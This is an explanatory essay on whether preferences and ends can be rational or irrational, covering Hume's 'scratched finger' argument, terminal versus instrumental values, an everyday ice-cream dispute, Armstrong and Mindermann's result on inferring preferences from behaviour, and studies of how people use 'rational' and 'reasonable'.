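# Whether preferences can be rational or irrational, and how wisdom about ends differs from skill with means

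## Ends, means and what it is to call a preference irrational

Whether preferences can be rational or irrational is a question in the philosophy of practical reason, which studies how people decide what to do. Almost everyone accepts that beliefs can be irrational, and that a person can choose badly among the ways of getting what she wants. Philosophers disagree more about whether the wants themselves can be irrational. People readily call wants irrational in ordinary speech, but a tradition going back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, holds that reason cannot assess what a person wants for its own sake. Other philosophers answer that some wants are foolish or empty, and that recognising this is a use of reason, or of something that deserves the older name of wisdom. Much of the disagreement comes from a few words that everyday speech uses loosely.

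### Preferences, ends and means

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody (X might be better than Y even if nobody prefers it), and comparative because it relates two things, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one. "Want" is a looser word, but for most purposes, to want a thing is to prefer having it to going without it.

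A means is something a person wants only because she expects it to bring about something else. An end, or terminal value, is something she wants for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with someone who wants chocolate. She plans to drive to the supermarket to buy some, so she puts her car keys in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so she takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. She no longer wants to drive, open the car door or have the keys, because she wanted those things only as means of getting chocolate from the supermarket, but she still wants chocolate.

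This suggests that we can test whether someone wants a thing only as a means by removing the result they expect from it and seeing whether they still want it. The shopper still wants chocolate after the news about the shop, but perhaps they want it only for the pleasure of eating it and would lose interest if it turned tasteless. So the case shows that they want the keys for the sake of the chocolate, but not whether they want the chocolate for its own sake. Yudkowsky's own example of a means mistaken for an end is "reducing crime", which people arguing about gun control easily treat as an end in itself, although they care about it for the sake of human lives and happiness.

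Something can also remain an end when another end outweighs it. A man may want his sister to recover from pneumonia, but he would let her die if her recovery would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. It would be strange to conclude that he had only wanted her alive as a means to the safety of the planet.

A simple model of choice makes the distinction exact. Let U(O) be a number for how much a person values an outcome O, and let P(O|A) be the probability she gives to that outcome if she performs the act A. The expected utility of the act is then

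EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O|A),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the person picks the act for which the total is highest. In the case of the sister, Yudkowsky sets the utility of her living at 1 and of her dying at 0. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living and without it 0.3, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and her brother gives her the drug. Her survival appears in U. Penicillin does not; all its value comes from P. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that its absence cures it, he would fight just as hard to keep the drug away from her, and no end of his would have changed.

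Instrumental rationality, or skill with means, is choosing means that serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. The model is a sketch of this skill and takes U as given. A brother who assigned the 1 to his sister's death would withhold the penicillin by the same calculation, and the formula would provide no grounds for criticizing him.

### Three charges

People who call a preference irrational may be making any of three complaints, and it helps to give each a name.

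To call a preference mistaken is to say that it rests on a false belief or serves the person's ends badly. A shopper may prefer fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and if she stops believing this, she may well lose the preference. People can also serve their ends badly by neglecting them. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe someone who intends to go to medical school, believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it.

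A false belief, though, is weak ground for calling a preference irrational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip also discuss a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. Eating it would serve her ends very badly, but few people would call her irrational for wanting to. To justify the charge, a critic has to show that she should have known better on the evidence she had, or that the means was a poor one even given what she believed. Otherwise it is fairer to call her mistaken.

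The charge of incoherence is that the preference does not fit with the person's other preferences. A coherence requirement is a rule about how preferences must fit together, and it is silent on what any one preference is for. The best-known is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. A person who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples breaks the rule, and an observer can tell as much without any opinion about fruit. (Whether transitivity binds every rational person is itself in dispute.)

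Kiesewetter and Worsnip give a parallel from belief. Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal thinks Ravi has good reasons for the second belief and an anarcho-capitalist thinks he has good reasons for the first, but both can see that the two beliefs are inconsistent. The fault is in the combination, so Ravi can fix it by giving up either belief. The would-be medical student can likewise fix her failure by sitting the exam or by giving up the plan to become a doctor, so many philosophers, including Kiesewetter and Worsnip, class it as incoherence too. It is classed as error here because the dispute over ends is about what can still be criticised once a person's means are in order.

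The charge of worthlessness is that the object of the preference is not worth wanting. Suppose a woman wants, for its own sake, that strangers should envy her. She knows what this costs her, she goes about it efficiently, and it clashes with nothing else she cares about. A friend who still calls her irrational is criticising the content of the end. Substantive rationality is the kind of rationality to which the friend appeals, a claimed kind that judges ends by their content. (In Kiesewetter and Worsnip the phrase has a wider use, for responding correctly to reasons in general, so that their examples include believing in astrology and staking one's life savings on a horse race.)

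A preference that escapes all three charges is not automatically rational. It may be non-rational, meaning that it is outside the reach of rational assessment and so neither rational nor irrational. Digestion is non-rational, since it can go badly without anyone having reasoned badly. Calling something irrational implies that it could have been rational. So a philosopher who holds that ends are non-rational cannot call the pursuit of envy irrational, and also cannot call the pursuit of knowledge or kindness rational. She can still detest an end and work against the people who have it.

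Philosophers disagree about how many of the charges of irrationality are sound. On the narrowest view, only the charge of error is. A preference can rest on a bad belief or be for a poor means to an end, but a person whose ends conflict has a practical problem and is not being irrational.

A broader position also counts preferences as irrational when they are incoherent. Its defenders assess preferences in sets, so they fault preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but they never fault a single end on its own.

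On the widest position, all three charges are sound. A person with true beliefs, effective means and orderly preferences may still be irrational if what she wants is not worth wanting.

The Humean view, that reason assesses beliefs and means but not ends, is compatible with either of the positions that reject the charge of worthlessness. Most Humeans today accept coherence requirements, according to *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024), and these requirements let Humeans say more about ends than one might expect. Someone's desire for leisure may have to give way if it frustrates a career that matters more to her. But this verdict depends entirely on which she cares about more, and the same reasoning would have counted against the career if she had cared more about leisure. The drawback of going no further than this is clearest in ethics. *Rationality, instrumental* (Way 2012)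 points out that if practical rationality is only instrumental rationality, it is not always rational to be moral.

### What could make an end not worth wanting

The charge of worthlessness needs a standard, and it is not obvious where one would come from. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that rational criticism of ends seems to presuppose objective values or norms, independent of what people happen to be motivated to pursue. Realism about value provides such a standard by holding that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone's attitudes are. If realism is true, the charge means that the woman who lives to be envied is mistaken, much as she might be about a date or a distance.

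Still, realism about the worth of ends is not enough to show that a preference is irrational. If the worth of an end is a fact, a person can be blamelessly ignorant of it, as Lois is of the salmonella. The realist has to add that the person could have known it. Some philosophers, including Broome, also use "rationality" only for coherence, while agreeing that people have reasons for and against what they do. How far this disagreement is about words is open to debate. Either way, one can believe that some ends are worthless without calling them irrational.

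The rival to realism is the attitude-dependent view, on which what is worth wanting for a person rests on that person's own evaluative attitudes. It has everyday cases on its side. Some people like to dance and others detest it, and this seems to make a difference to what each has reason to do. (A realist can reply that the reason lies in the enjoyment, and that the desire merely goes along with it.)

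On the attitude-dependent view, a critic can still call an end worthless, but only in the limited sense that the person would drop it by her own standards after thinking calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the term "ideally considered" for the preferences she would have after such thinking. But this kind of reflection mostly removes false beliefs and inner conflict, so the charge of worthlessness largely repeats those two charges. If the wish for envy survives, the critic has no further objection. Kiesewetter and Worsnip also report that an incoherent set of attitudes can usually be repaired in more than one way, so there may be no single answer to what a person would want if she were coherent. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard try to reach firmer conclusions from a similar starting point. They argue that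 certain principles bind anyone who wills anything at all, in which case every person's own will would rule out some ends.

Critics may also challenge an end with a debunking argument, which holds that the origin of an attitude removes our justification for it. If the woman wants to be envied only because her parents rewarded her for provoking envy, she may lose her grounds for thinking that being envied is worthwhile. This does not show that being envied is worthless, since an end with a disreputable origin might still be good.

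Many people reject the charge of worthlessness because a scientific picture of the world seems to have no room for objective values. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that this argument also counts against a norm its users usually want to keep, the rule that one must take the necessary means to one's ends. That rule, too, is supposed to bind people whether or not they care to comply, so anyone who keeps it while rejecting other objective norms needs to explain why. A thoroughgoing sceptic can reject it as well, and Wallace and Kiesewetter think Hume may well have intended to. Their objection therefore shows that the narrowest position does not follow automatically from a scientific outlook, but it does not establish that reason can judge ends.

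### Rationality for means, wisdom for ends

One proposal is to use "rationality" for skill with means and "wisdom" for skill with ends, meaning competence about which ends to have and how much each matters. The woman who pursues envy efficiently would then be rational but unwise, and the friend could accept the Humean's use of "rational" while still criticizing her ends.

Reserving the word "wisdom" for judgment about ends is too tidy to describe how people use it. Grimm (2014) argues in *Wisdom* that wisdom is knowledge of how to live well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), he thinks this requires knowing what is good or important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it, which is a matter of means. Robert Nozick's list of what the wise person understands, quoted in the same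 entry, includes both the most important goals of life and the means of reaching them without sacrificing too much. Aristotle distinguished wisdom from cleverness, but he too expected the wise to deliberate well about how to get things done. The proposal therefore applies the word to only one part of the traditional virtue, which is harmless if it is treated as a choice of terms and not as an argument.

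In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber called an action instrumentally rational when the actor uses expectations about things and other people as means to ends that he has calculated. He called an action value-rational when the actor performs it out of a conscious belief in its value for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. This distinction should not be confused with the one between skill with means and wisdom about ends, because it sorts actions by what moves people to do them and does not judge their ends. A fanatic who dies for a contemptible cause may be as value-rational as a martyr for a good one. Max Horkheimer, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School, came closer to the present question. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (1995) takes from him a contrast between "subjective reason", which looks for means to purposes that people more or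 less take for granted, and "objective reason", with which they reflect on their goals and try to work out what preferences they ought to hold.

Any account of wisdom as being good at choosing ends has to show that ends can be chosen well or badly, and that the difference does not simply follow the chooser's opinion. This difference is easy to find with means, since a doctor can see whether the patient recovers. If ends are entirely non-rational, nobody's ends are better chosen than anyone else's, and we call people wise only for sharing our tastes. The comparison with ordinary skills raises two other difficulties. Cheng-hung Tsai, who defends a skill theory of wisdom, concedes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone with a practical skill need not deliberate about its end. A locksmith can be excellent at opening doors without having a view about which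 doors should be open. Matt Stichter also worries about learning, because skills develop through feedback and it is hard to find out whether one is getting moral questions right.

On any view, people can have some skill in identifying their own ends. They are often wrong about what these are, and Yudkowsky compares discovering them to archaeology. Someone who realizes that she cared about reducing crime only because it would save lives has used this skill well, and a Humean can admire her for it, but she has discovered only what she already wanted. Defenders of the attitude-dependent view can add a skill in working out what one would stand by after reflection. Valerie Tiberius's theory of wisdom is roughly of this kind, since it defines wisdom in terms of living a life one could sincerely endorse on reflection. Realists mean a more ambitious skill, that of finding out what is worth wanting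 even when one's present attitudes, and those one would reach by making them more coherent, all favor something else.

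## The ice-cream stop and everyday charges of irrationality

Outside philosophy, people are mostly called irrational in small disagreements about what somebody wants. Daystar Eld (2024) examines one such disagreement in *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality. Eld is a therapist who has worked with many people from that community.

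Ash and Bryce are on their way home from dinner when Ash sees an ice-cream shop and wants to stop. When Bryce asks why, Ash says it will be tasty. Bryce objects that people evolved to enjoy sugar and dairy, that ice cream might make Ash put on weight, earn less and die sooner, and that the money would do more good if she spent it on malaria nets. Ash grants all this but still wants the ice cream, and Bryce tells her that's stupid. Daystar Eld expects most readers to see that something has gone wrong, but thinks many would start to doubt themselves if Bryce had said "irrational" instead.

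Bryce has trouble supporting any of the three charges from the previous section. He can't accuse Ash of error, because she accepts his facts and the shop is a good place to get ice cream. He could accuse her of incoherence if she cared more about her health than about dessert, but he hasn't asked whether she does. The malaria nets count against the stop only if Ash already cares enough about the people who would sleep under them. If she doesn't, Bryce is left with the charge of worthlessness.

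### Where rational criticism begins

Daystar Eld uses "rationality" to mean forming as few false beliefs as possible and acting in the way that best fulfils one's goals. To call Ash irrational, then, a critic has to show that he understands her goals and that she is likely to miss them because of something he knows and she doesn't, and Bryce has shown neither. On this account, a want is something Ash either feels or doesn't, much like feeling hungry or hot. It isn't a claim about the world, so it can't be wrong.

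A second example, about washing up, shows where criticism can start. A woman wants her partner to help with the housework, although the partner earns five times as much as she does and so has time that is "worth more". Daystar Eld says that rationality has nothing to do with this want, or with her wish that the partner would sometimes do the dishes to show that they value her time. But suppose she refuses every other arrangement and insists that a partner who never does the dishes doesn't love her. She now holds a belief that may be unjustified, and she has issued an ultimatum that may end a relationship that matters more to her than the dishes do. The belief and the ultimatum are open to rational criticism, but the underlying want is not. If she tries other solutions, listens to the arguments and still decides against living with someone who never helps, Daystar Eld would call her unusual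 but not irrational.

This conclusion follows partly from the definition. If rationality consists only of accurate belief and effective action, no want can be irrational, however strange. A philosopher who thinks some ends are foolish will reject that definition, and the story of Ash and Bryce does not prove her wrong.

In the washing-up example, a person who wants her partner to do the dishes as a sign of respect wants it at least partly as a means. If she found out that he washes up only because he likes having his hands in warm water, she might lose interest. Her wish would then have rested on a false belief about what the washing-up showed, and a friend could fairly have called the wish mistaken. Daystar Eld can reply that the friend has criticized the belief, not the want. But that may be only a difference in wording, since people who call a wish mistaken often mean only that it rests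 on a false belief.

One reader of the essay similarly suggested that Bryce may only be disputing Ash's choice of means, since she says she wants the ice cream because it tastes good and will make her happy. Bryce does then offer her something tasty but healthier. Ash says she might accept it, but that right now she wants ice cream. Daystar Eld replied that Bryce assumes a healthier treat could replace ice cream and doesn't listen when Ash says otherwise. Ash may well care about her health, but this doesn't commit her to putting it first in every decision.

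Another reader suggested replacing the ice cream with methamphetamine, which makes Bryce look like a good friend for objecting. Daystar Eld replied that there are much stronger reasons against taking methamphetamine, and that Ash would be much more irrational if she took it anyway, but that wanting it is still separate from choosing it. The reply is consistent, and it shows how narrow the thesis is. Bryce can still argue as hard as he likes against stopping for ice cream, provided he connects his case to something Ash cares about, but he can't call her irrational for wanting some.

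### Whether wants and beliefs come apart

Several readers objected that people don't divide neatly into beliefs, which can be wrong, and wants, which can't. One of them pointed out that wants respond to experience much as beliefs do. Someone may dislike the idea of pu-erh tea ice cream, dislike the first taste, and enjoy it after a few more. A flavor may become appealing because high-status people eat it, or repellent because the person was violently ill after eating it. Daystar Eld agreed that wants change in these ways, and added only that nobody can decide on the spot to dislike a pizza they are enjoying.

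Wants change, but this does not show that they can be irrational. Suppose Ash eats pistachio ice cream after a bad curry and spends the night being sick. She may know that the curry was to blame and still feel queasy at the sight of pistachio for years. If she *believed* that pistachio had poisoned her, she would be ignoring her evidence. But she didn't infer her queasiness from anything, and it needn't go away when she learns more. Many tastes change like this, through causes that give the person no reason for the change.

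Other readers argued, more convincingly, that many wants contain predictions. A smoker who wants another cigarette likes the feeling of smoking, but the urge also makes the cigarette seem like a good idea, which may contradict everything the smoker knows. Daystar Eld's own description of wants as complex forms of "predicted pain and pleasure" supports the objection, since predictions can be false. If Ash wants to stop because she expects the ice cream to taste as it did when she was eight, Bryce could reasonably point out that it has disappointed her every time since.

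It is harder to say what the smoker gets wrong. Another reader observed that the smoker expects to feel better in the next few minutes and is right, and may also expect to regret the cigarette later and be right about that too. Neither prediction determines how much a pleasure now should count against a risk of illness in thirty years. Some smokers have false beliefs about the risk, but a smoker with none might still smoke. Her critic then has to say that she cares about the wrong things, or that the things she cares about are inconsistent with each other.

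Daystar Eld also resists this last complaint, arguing that "inconsistent preferences" make sense only if you picture a person as a single unit, when brains have many parts that need not agree. A reader replied that the same argument would excuse inconsistent beliefs, which are also held in a brain with many parts, and nobody thinks those are beyond criticism. This seems right up to a point, but someone with contradictory beliefs, like Ravi with his views on taxes, must be wrong about something, while someone whose wants conflict need not be. A person can want to go to the party and also want to stay at home, and be right about what each would be like.

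The trouble comes from using "want" for both urges and preferences. Ash can feel urges to stop and to get home without being at fault. But she can't coherently prefer stopping to walking on and walking on to stopping, all things considered, at the same time. So Daystar Eld's thesis is more convincing about urges, which resemble hunger, than about preferences, which people form partly by thinking about what things are like and what they lead to. The readers' objection shows that few everyday wants involve no beliefs. But after correcting every belief, a critic needs a further argument to criticize any want that remains.

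### Judging a preference by other preferences

One reader described being very careful, after moving to a new city, about which shops to enter for the first time. If this person stops once for ice cream on the way home, they will probably stop there dozens or hundreds of times, so the real choice is between a lot of ice cream and none. It is also partly a choice about what to want, because they will crave the ice cream less if they never start going. If people can cultivate their preferences in this way, perhaps others can hold them responsible for those preferences.

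In *Rational responsibility for preferences and moral responsibility for character traits*, the philosopher Donald W. Bruckner argues that preferences can be rationally assessed, whereas the orthodox theory of rational choice takes them as given. He assesses a preference by whether holding it and acting on it helps or hinders the satisfaction of the person's other, more important preferences. He then draws on how moral philosophers hold people responsible for their character traits to sketch parallel ways of judging when someone is responsible for a preference.

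Ash can be irrational for wanting ice cream even though she can't stop wanting it tonight, as the parallel with character shows. A bad-tempered man can't become patient tonight either, but people still hold his temper against him if he has let it grow for years. Similarly, Ash may be unable to control her craving outside the shop but still have some control over whether she has it next spring.

By Bruckner's test, Ash's taste for ice cream is irrational if it gets in the way of something that matters more to her, such as staying well enough to see her children grow up. It isn't irrational if ice cream matters more to her than the small loss of health. The woman who won't live with a man who leaves the dishes may also have an irrational preference, if she wants a lasting relationship more than an equal division of chores and keeps losing good partners over chores. Bruckner and Daystar Eld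 could both criticize her ultimatum for defeating her wider aims, but Bruckner would extend the criticism to the preference that keeps producing ultimatums. His view works better when a preference does harm without leading to any particular foolish act, as when a craving that Ash always resists spoils her concentration every afternoon.

Bruckner's test never judges a preference by its content, so a Humean can accept it, but a critic of ends might want more. By this test, a swindler's preference for honesty would be irrational if his one scruple about lying kept getting in the way of his career. The test also can't fault a person's most important preferences, because there are no more important ones for them to hinder. And it depends on what "important" means. If it means "important to Ash", Bryce has to find out what is important to Ash. If it means "worth caring about", Bryce is making the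 judgment about ends that he was trying to avoid.

### What Bryce can learn by watching

If Ash stops for ice cream every week, she may care more about ice cream than about her health, or she may have very little self-control. Bryce can't tell which from her behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that try to work out what people want by observing them, but the result applies equally to human observers.

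They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A policy, π, gives the action she takes in every situation. A reward function, R, represents what she wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her skill, bias and confusion. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, meaning that someone who wanted those things and planned that way would do what she does.

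Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So Ash's behavior is compatible with any set of wants, if Bryce is free to suppose that Ash is irrational in just the right way.

Three of the pairs Armstrong and Mindermann construct are easy to apply to the shop, where Ash could walk on but stops.

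| Planner | Reward for stopping | Reward for walking on | What the pair implies about Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to stop, and chooses perfectly |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She wants not to stop, and chooses as badly as possible |
| Stops whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing, and stops anyway |

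All three pairs predict that Ash will stop. Watching her for longer doesn't help us choose between them, because each can be extended to fit everything she does. The first, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever action Ash takes in each situation and 0 to the alternatives. Under this pair, if she feels for her purse in an empty pocket, she wanted to feel in an empty pocket. Armstrong and Mindermann allow their observer to know the whole policy in advance, and the pairs still fit equally well.

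Some invented numbers make the disagreement between Ash and Bryce precise. Ash might say that the ice cream is worth 0.6 to her tonight, that it does 0.3 of harm to her later health, and that she counts both in full. The total is 0.3, so she stops. Bryce might think that the harm is 0.9 by her own standards, but that she counts later harm at half its size. She then gets 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 and stops, although the true total is −0.3. Ash stops in both cases, but her choice is sensible if she is right and against her own interests if Bryce is right.

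Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, doesn't work either. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Ash contains her policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program that has the policy needs only a few more instructions to build each of the three pairs in the table. So these absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits her.

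They also show that every account of Ash has an opposite that fits her behaviour equally well. If we reverse the sign of every reward in Bryce's account, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it starts, the two changes cancel out. In this version Ash dislikes the taste and welcomes the damage to her health, but she still goes to the counter because she plans against her own preferences. This takes hardly any more code than Bryce's version, so he cannot use simplicity to choose between what he thinks Ash wants and its exact opposite.

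These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it would need so much detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and affected it more for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to quantify such effects for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Bryce would still be wrong if the conjecture were false, because the mirror image alone is enough to refute him.

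The argument doesn't imply that simplicity is useless in physics. A physicist could also reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, but a physicist who only wants predictions can use either version, since both predict the same things. Bryce wants to know what Ash prefers, and the two accounts of Ash disagree completely about that. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws the same distinction between treating people as having preferences in order to predict them and doing so in order to find out what would satisfy them.

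In practice, people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One candidate is that people usually mean what they say. Bryce can ask Ash how much she cares about her health, but her answer is one more piece of behavior, and some planner would produce the same answer from the opposite preference. He would be silly not to assume that she means what she says, but without that assumption he can't learn what she wants from her answer.

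Looking at how a person reached a decision might also help show what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand and calling a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could observe the process in her head might see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's behavior, but would still have to know what each part of the process represented.

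Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is loose, since it is presumably a fact that Ash wants ice cream, even if her behavior doesn't prove it. Their theorem leaves open whether ends can be irrational, but it does rule out judging someone rational or irrational from behavior alone. When Bryce calls the stop irrational, he has already assumed something about what Ash wants, and so has a friend who says she obviously just likes ice cream.

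### What people mean by "rational" and "reasonable"

Ash and Bryce are quarrelling partly over the word "rational", and psychologists have studied how people use it. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, compared it with "reasonable". They asked 239 online workers for three words to describe each kind of person. The workers tended to call the rational person logical and analytical, and the reasonable person honest, fair and kind. The researchers also collected the hundred nouns that most often followed each adjective in more than five billion words of online news. Coders classed 33% of the nouns after "rational" as abstract or focused on the individual, compared with 6% of those after "reasonable". They classed 4% of the nouns after "rational" as related to context or other people, compared with 40% of those after "reasonable".

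Several of the experiments used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept. Participants expected a reasonable person to give between 7 and 20% more than a rational one. The partial eta squared (roughly, the share of the variation that this difference accounts for, from 0 to 1) was 0.28 among 207 Canadian students who answered about both kinds of person, but 0.027 among 986 online workers who each answered about only one. Asking about both probably encourages people to contrast them, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what each word brings to mind on its own.

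The words had less influence on what participants chose for themselves. Grossmann and colleagues had 1,116 people recall either a rational or a reasonable action and then play the game. Those who recalled a reasonable action offered $4.28 on average, and those who recalled a rational one offered $3.96. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players can cooperate or profit at the other's expense, 303 of 387 participants expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational person to. But participants thought it reasonable, though not kind, for a player to stop cooperating with someone who had taken advantage of her.

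The researchers repeated the Dictator Game in Pakistan with about 600 bank employees, street merchants and rural people who lived mostly by barter. Participants again expected more generosity from the reasonable person. The gap was clear among the merchants and the barterers, but it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold among the bank employees.

Grossmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary people see rationality as maximizing one's preferences, which sounds close to skill with means. The games don't quite support this conclusion. A player who wants an even split maximizes her preferences by giving away $5. Participants who expected the rational player to keep more seem to have assumed that a rational person wants money for herself, which is an assumption about ends. The everyday use of "rational" is therefore less tidy than Daystar Eld's, which implies nothing about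 what anyone should want. Bryce may be relying on the everyday use when he mentions Ash's income.

The results also suggest that "irrational" is often the wrong word for what people are complaining about. The woman who says that her partner must wash up or he doesn't love her may be pursuing her own aims quite efficiently. Her friends are troubled because she gives his side no weight, and "unreasonable" would describe that better. The malaria nets are a similar case, since Bryce brings them up on behalf of other people. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 2,130 English speakers and 697 Mandarin speakers, found that people regard both rationality and reasonableness as forms of careful thought. Participants preferred rational judgment for roles with well-defined tasks, and reasonable judgment for roles where the problem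 is unclear. Deciding how much a pleasure should count against one's health looks more like the second sort of problem, since there is no agreed formula for it.

Studies of usage can show that two people are talking past each other and that common usage fully supports neither, but not whether ends are open to rational criticism. The participants in these experiments judged people and their choices, and nobody asked them whether it could be irrational to want something for its own sake. A survey with that question would show what people think, and they might be wrong. Even if every English speaker sided with Bryce, Ash could still ask him what mistake she makes in caring more about ice cream than about a slightly longer life.

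## Hume's scratched finger and the claim that ends lie outside reason

In Hume's view, Ash makes no mistake of reason. Hume writes in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. If that is true, nobody goes against reason by preferring ice cream to a slightly longer life. Hume offers the claim as the conclusion of an argument whose premises a reader can accept or reject.

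Hume argues against the old view that reason and passion conflict over what a person does, and that virtue consists in following reason. He uses "passion" more broadly than we do today. In *Of the will and direct passions* he counts desire and aversion among the passions, along with grief, joy, hope and fear, so whatever he proves about passions should also hold for wants and preferences. He tries to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it never opposes a passion.

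### The argument

Hume argues that reasoning alone can't move people to act. He assumes that all reasoning is either mathematical or about causes and effects. Mathematics moves nobody by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will settle his debts. Reasoning about causes doesn't move people by itself either, because nobody cares that one thing causes another if they are indifferent to both. So reasoning only directs an impulse that comes from somewhere else. Hume adds that only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, and concludes that reason, which supplies no impulses, can't hold back a passion. He then writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

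Even if this argument about impulses is right, it doesn't show that ends can't be irrational. It concerns what motivates people, and a criticism can be correct even if it motivates nobody. A gambler may go on believing that red is due after a statistician has explained that earlier spins don't affect the next one, but his belief is still unreasonable. The argument doesn't rule out that a want could be unreasonable in the same way, and just as hard to change.

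However, Hume has another argument that bears directly on whether a want can be unreasonable. He gives it briefly in this section and repeats it later in the *Treatise*, in a passage that Finlay (2023) quotes in *Against All Reason?* The argument has these steps.

1. Reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood.
2. Truth and falsehood consist in agreement or disagreement between an idea and what it represents.
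3. A passion represents nothing.
4. So a passion is neither true nor false.
5. So a passion is neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it.

The claim that passions represent nothing depends on Hume's theory of the mind. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which are strong perceptions such as sensations and feelings, and ideas, which are fainter copies of impressions, according to the definitions on Hume Texts Online. The memory of a toothache is a copy, possibly a bad one, of the toothache, which isn't itself a copy of anything. Hume classes passions as impressions too, and calls a passion an "original existence". He says his anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.

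Hume says that a passion that involves no mistake is neither rational nor irrational, because the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it. For him, a man who would accept a scratched finger to save the world is no more reasonable than a man who wouldn't.

### Hume's exceptions and his examples

People call passions unreasonable, and Hume grants that they have a point in two kinds of case. Someone may fear or hope for something that doesn't exist, like a child afraid of a wolf under the bed. Or someone may choose means that won't work because she is wrong about causes and effects. In both cases the passion ends once the person sees the error. Hume says he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but his longing stops as soon as someone convinces him that it doesn't.

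These cases involve error, but Hume says that even here "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". The child's belief in the wolf is unreasonable, and the fear only accompanies it. Daystar Eld said much the same about the woman who wanted help with the dishes.

Hume then gives three examples of preferences that he thinks reason can't fault. In one, a man prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. If he wants to keep his finger whole, he has chosen a terrible means, because the finger will be destroyed with everything else. For the example to work, he must know that he will lose the finger and mind only the scratch. He must also care very little about anyone in the world, since otherwise a critic could object that his preferences conflict, which coherence requirements forbid.

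In his next example, Hume imagines choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness. This preference is extremely selfless, whereas the one about the finger is extremely selfish. Together, the examples show that Hume thinks reason favors neither extreme, nor anything in between. They rule out the common misreading that he makes reason the servant of self-interest.

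The last example is about prudence. Hume says that preferring one's own "acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater good is no more contrary to reason than the earlier preferences. Because the person acknowledges which good is lesser, the preference doesn't rest on a miscalculation. Suppose a man knows that he would be better off in bed but stays up for another hand of cards. Hume compares such cases to a machine in which a one-pound weight lifts a hundred pounds because of where it sits. In the same way, the man's circumstances make him want the lesser pleasure more.

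Hume gives no support to the many people who doubt that reason requires anyone to be good but still assume that it requires people to look after themselves. Korsgaard (1999), who is on the opposite side of the debate, makes a similar point in *The Myth of Egoism*. She argues that a rule requiring people to take the means to their ends doesn't require them to prefer their greatest overall satisfaction to some particular thing they want. Anyone who adds that requirement has added a view about which ends to have.

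### Calm passions, madness and vice

Hume holds that reason never opposes a passion, and he explains apparent conflicts between the two as conflicts between calm and violent passions. Calm passions produce so little disturbance that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Reasoning also produces little disturbance, so people mistake calm passions for reason. Hume's examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. When someone writes a furious letter, sleeps on it and tears it up, it may feel to her as if reason has won, but on Hume's account a calmer passion has overcome her anger, perhaps affection for the recipient. Hume says that what people call strength of mind is the tendency of the calm passions to prevail over the violent ones.

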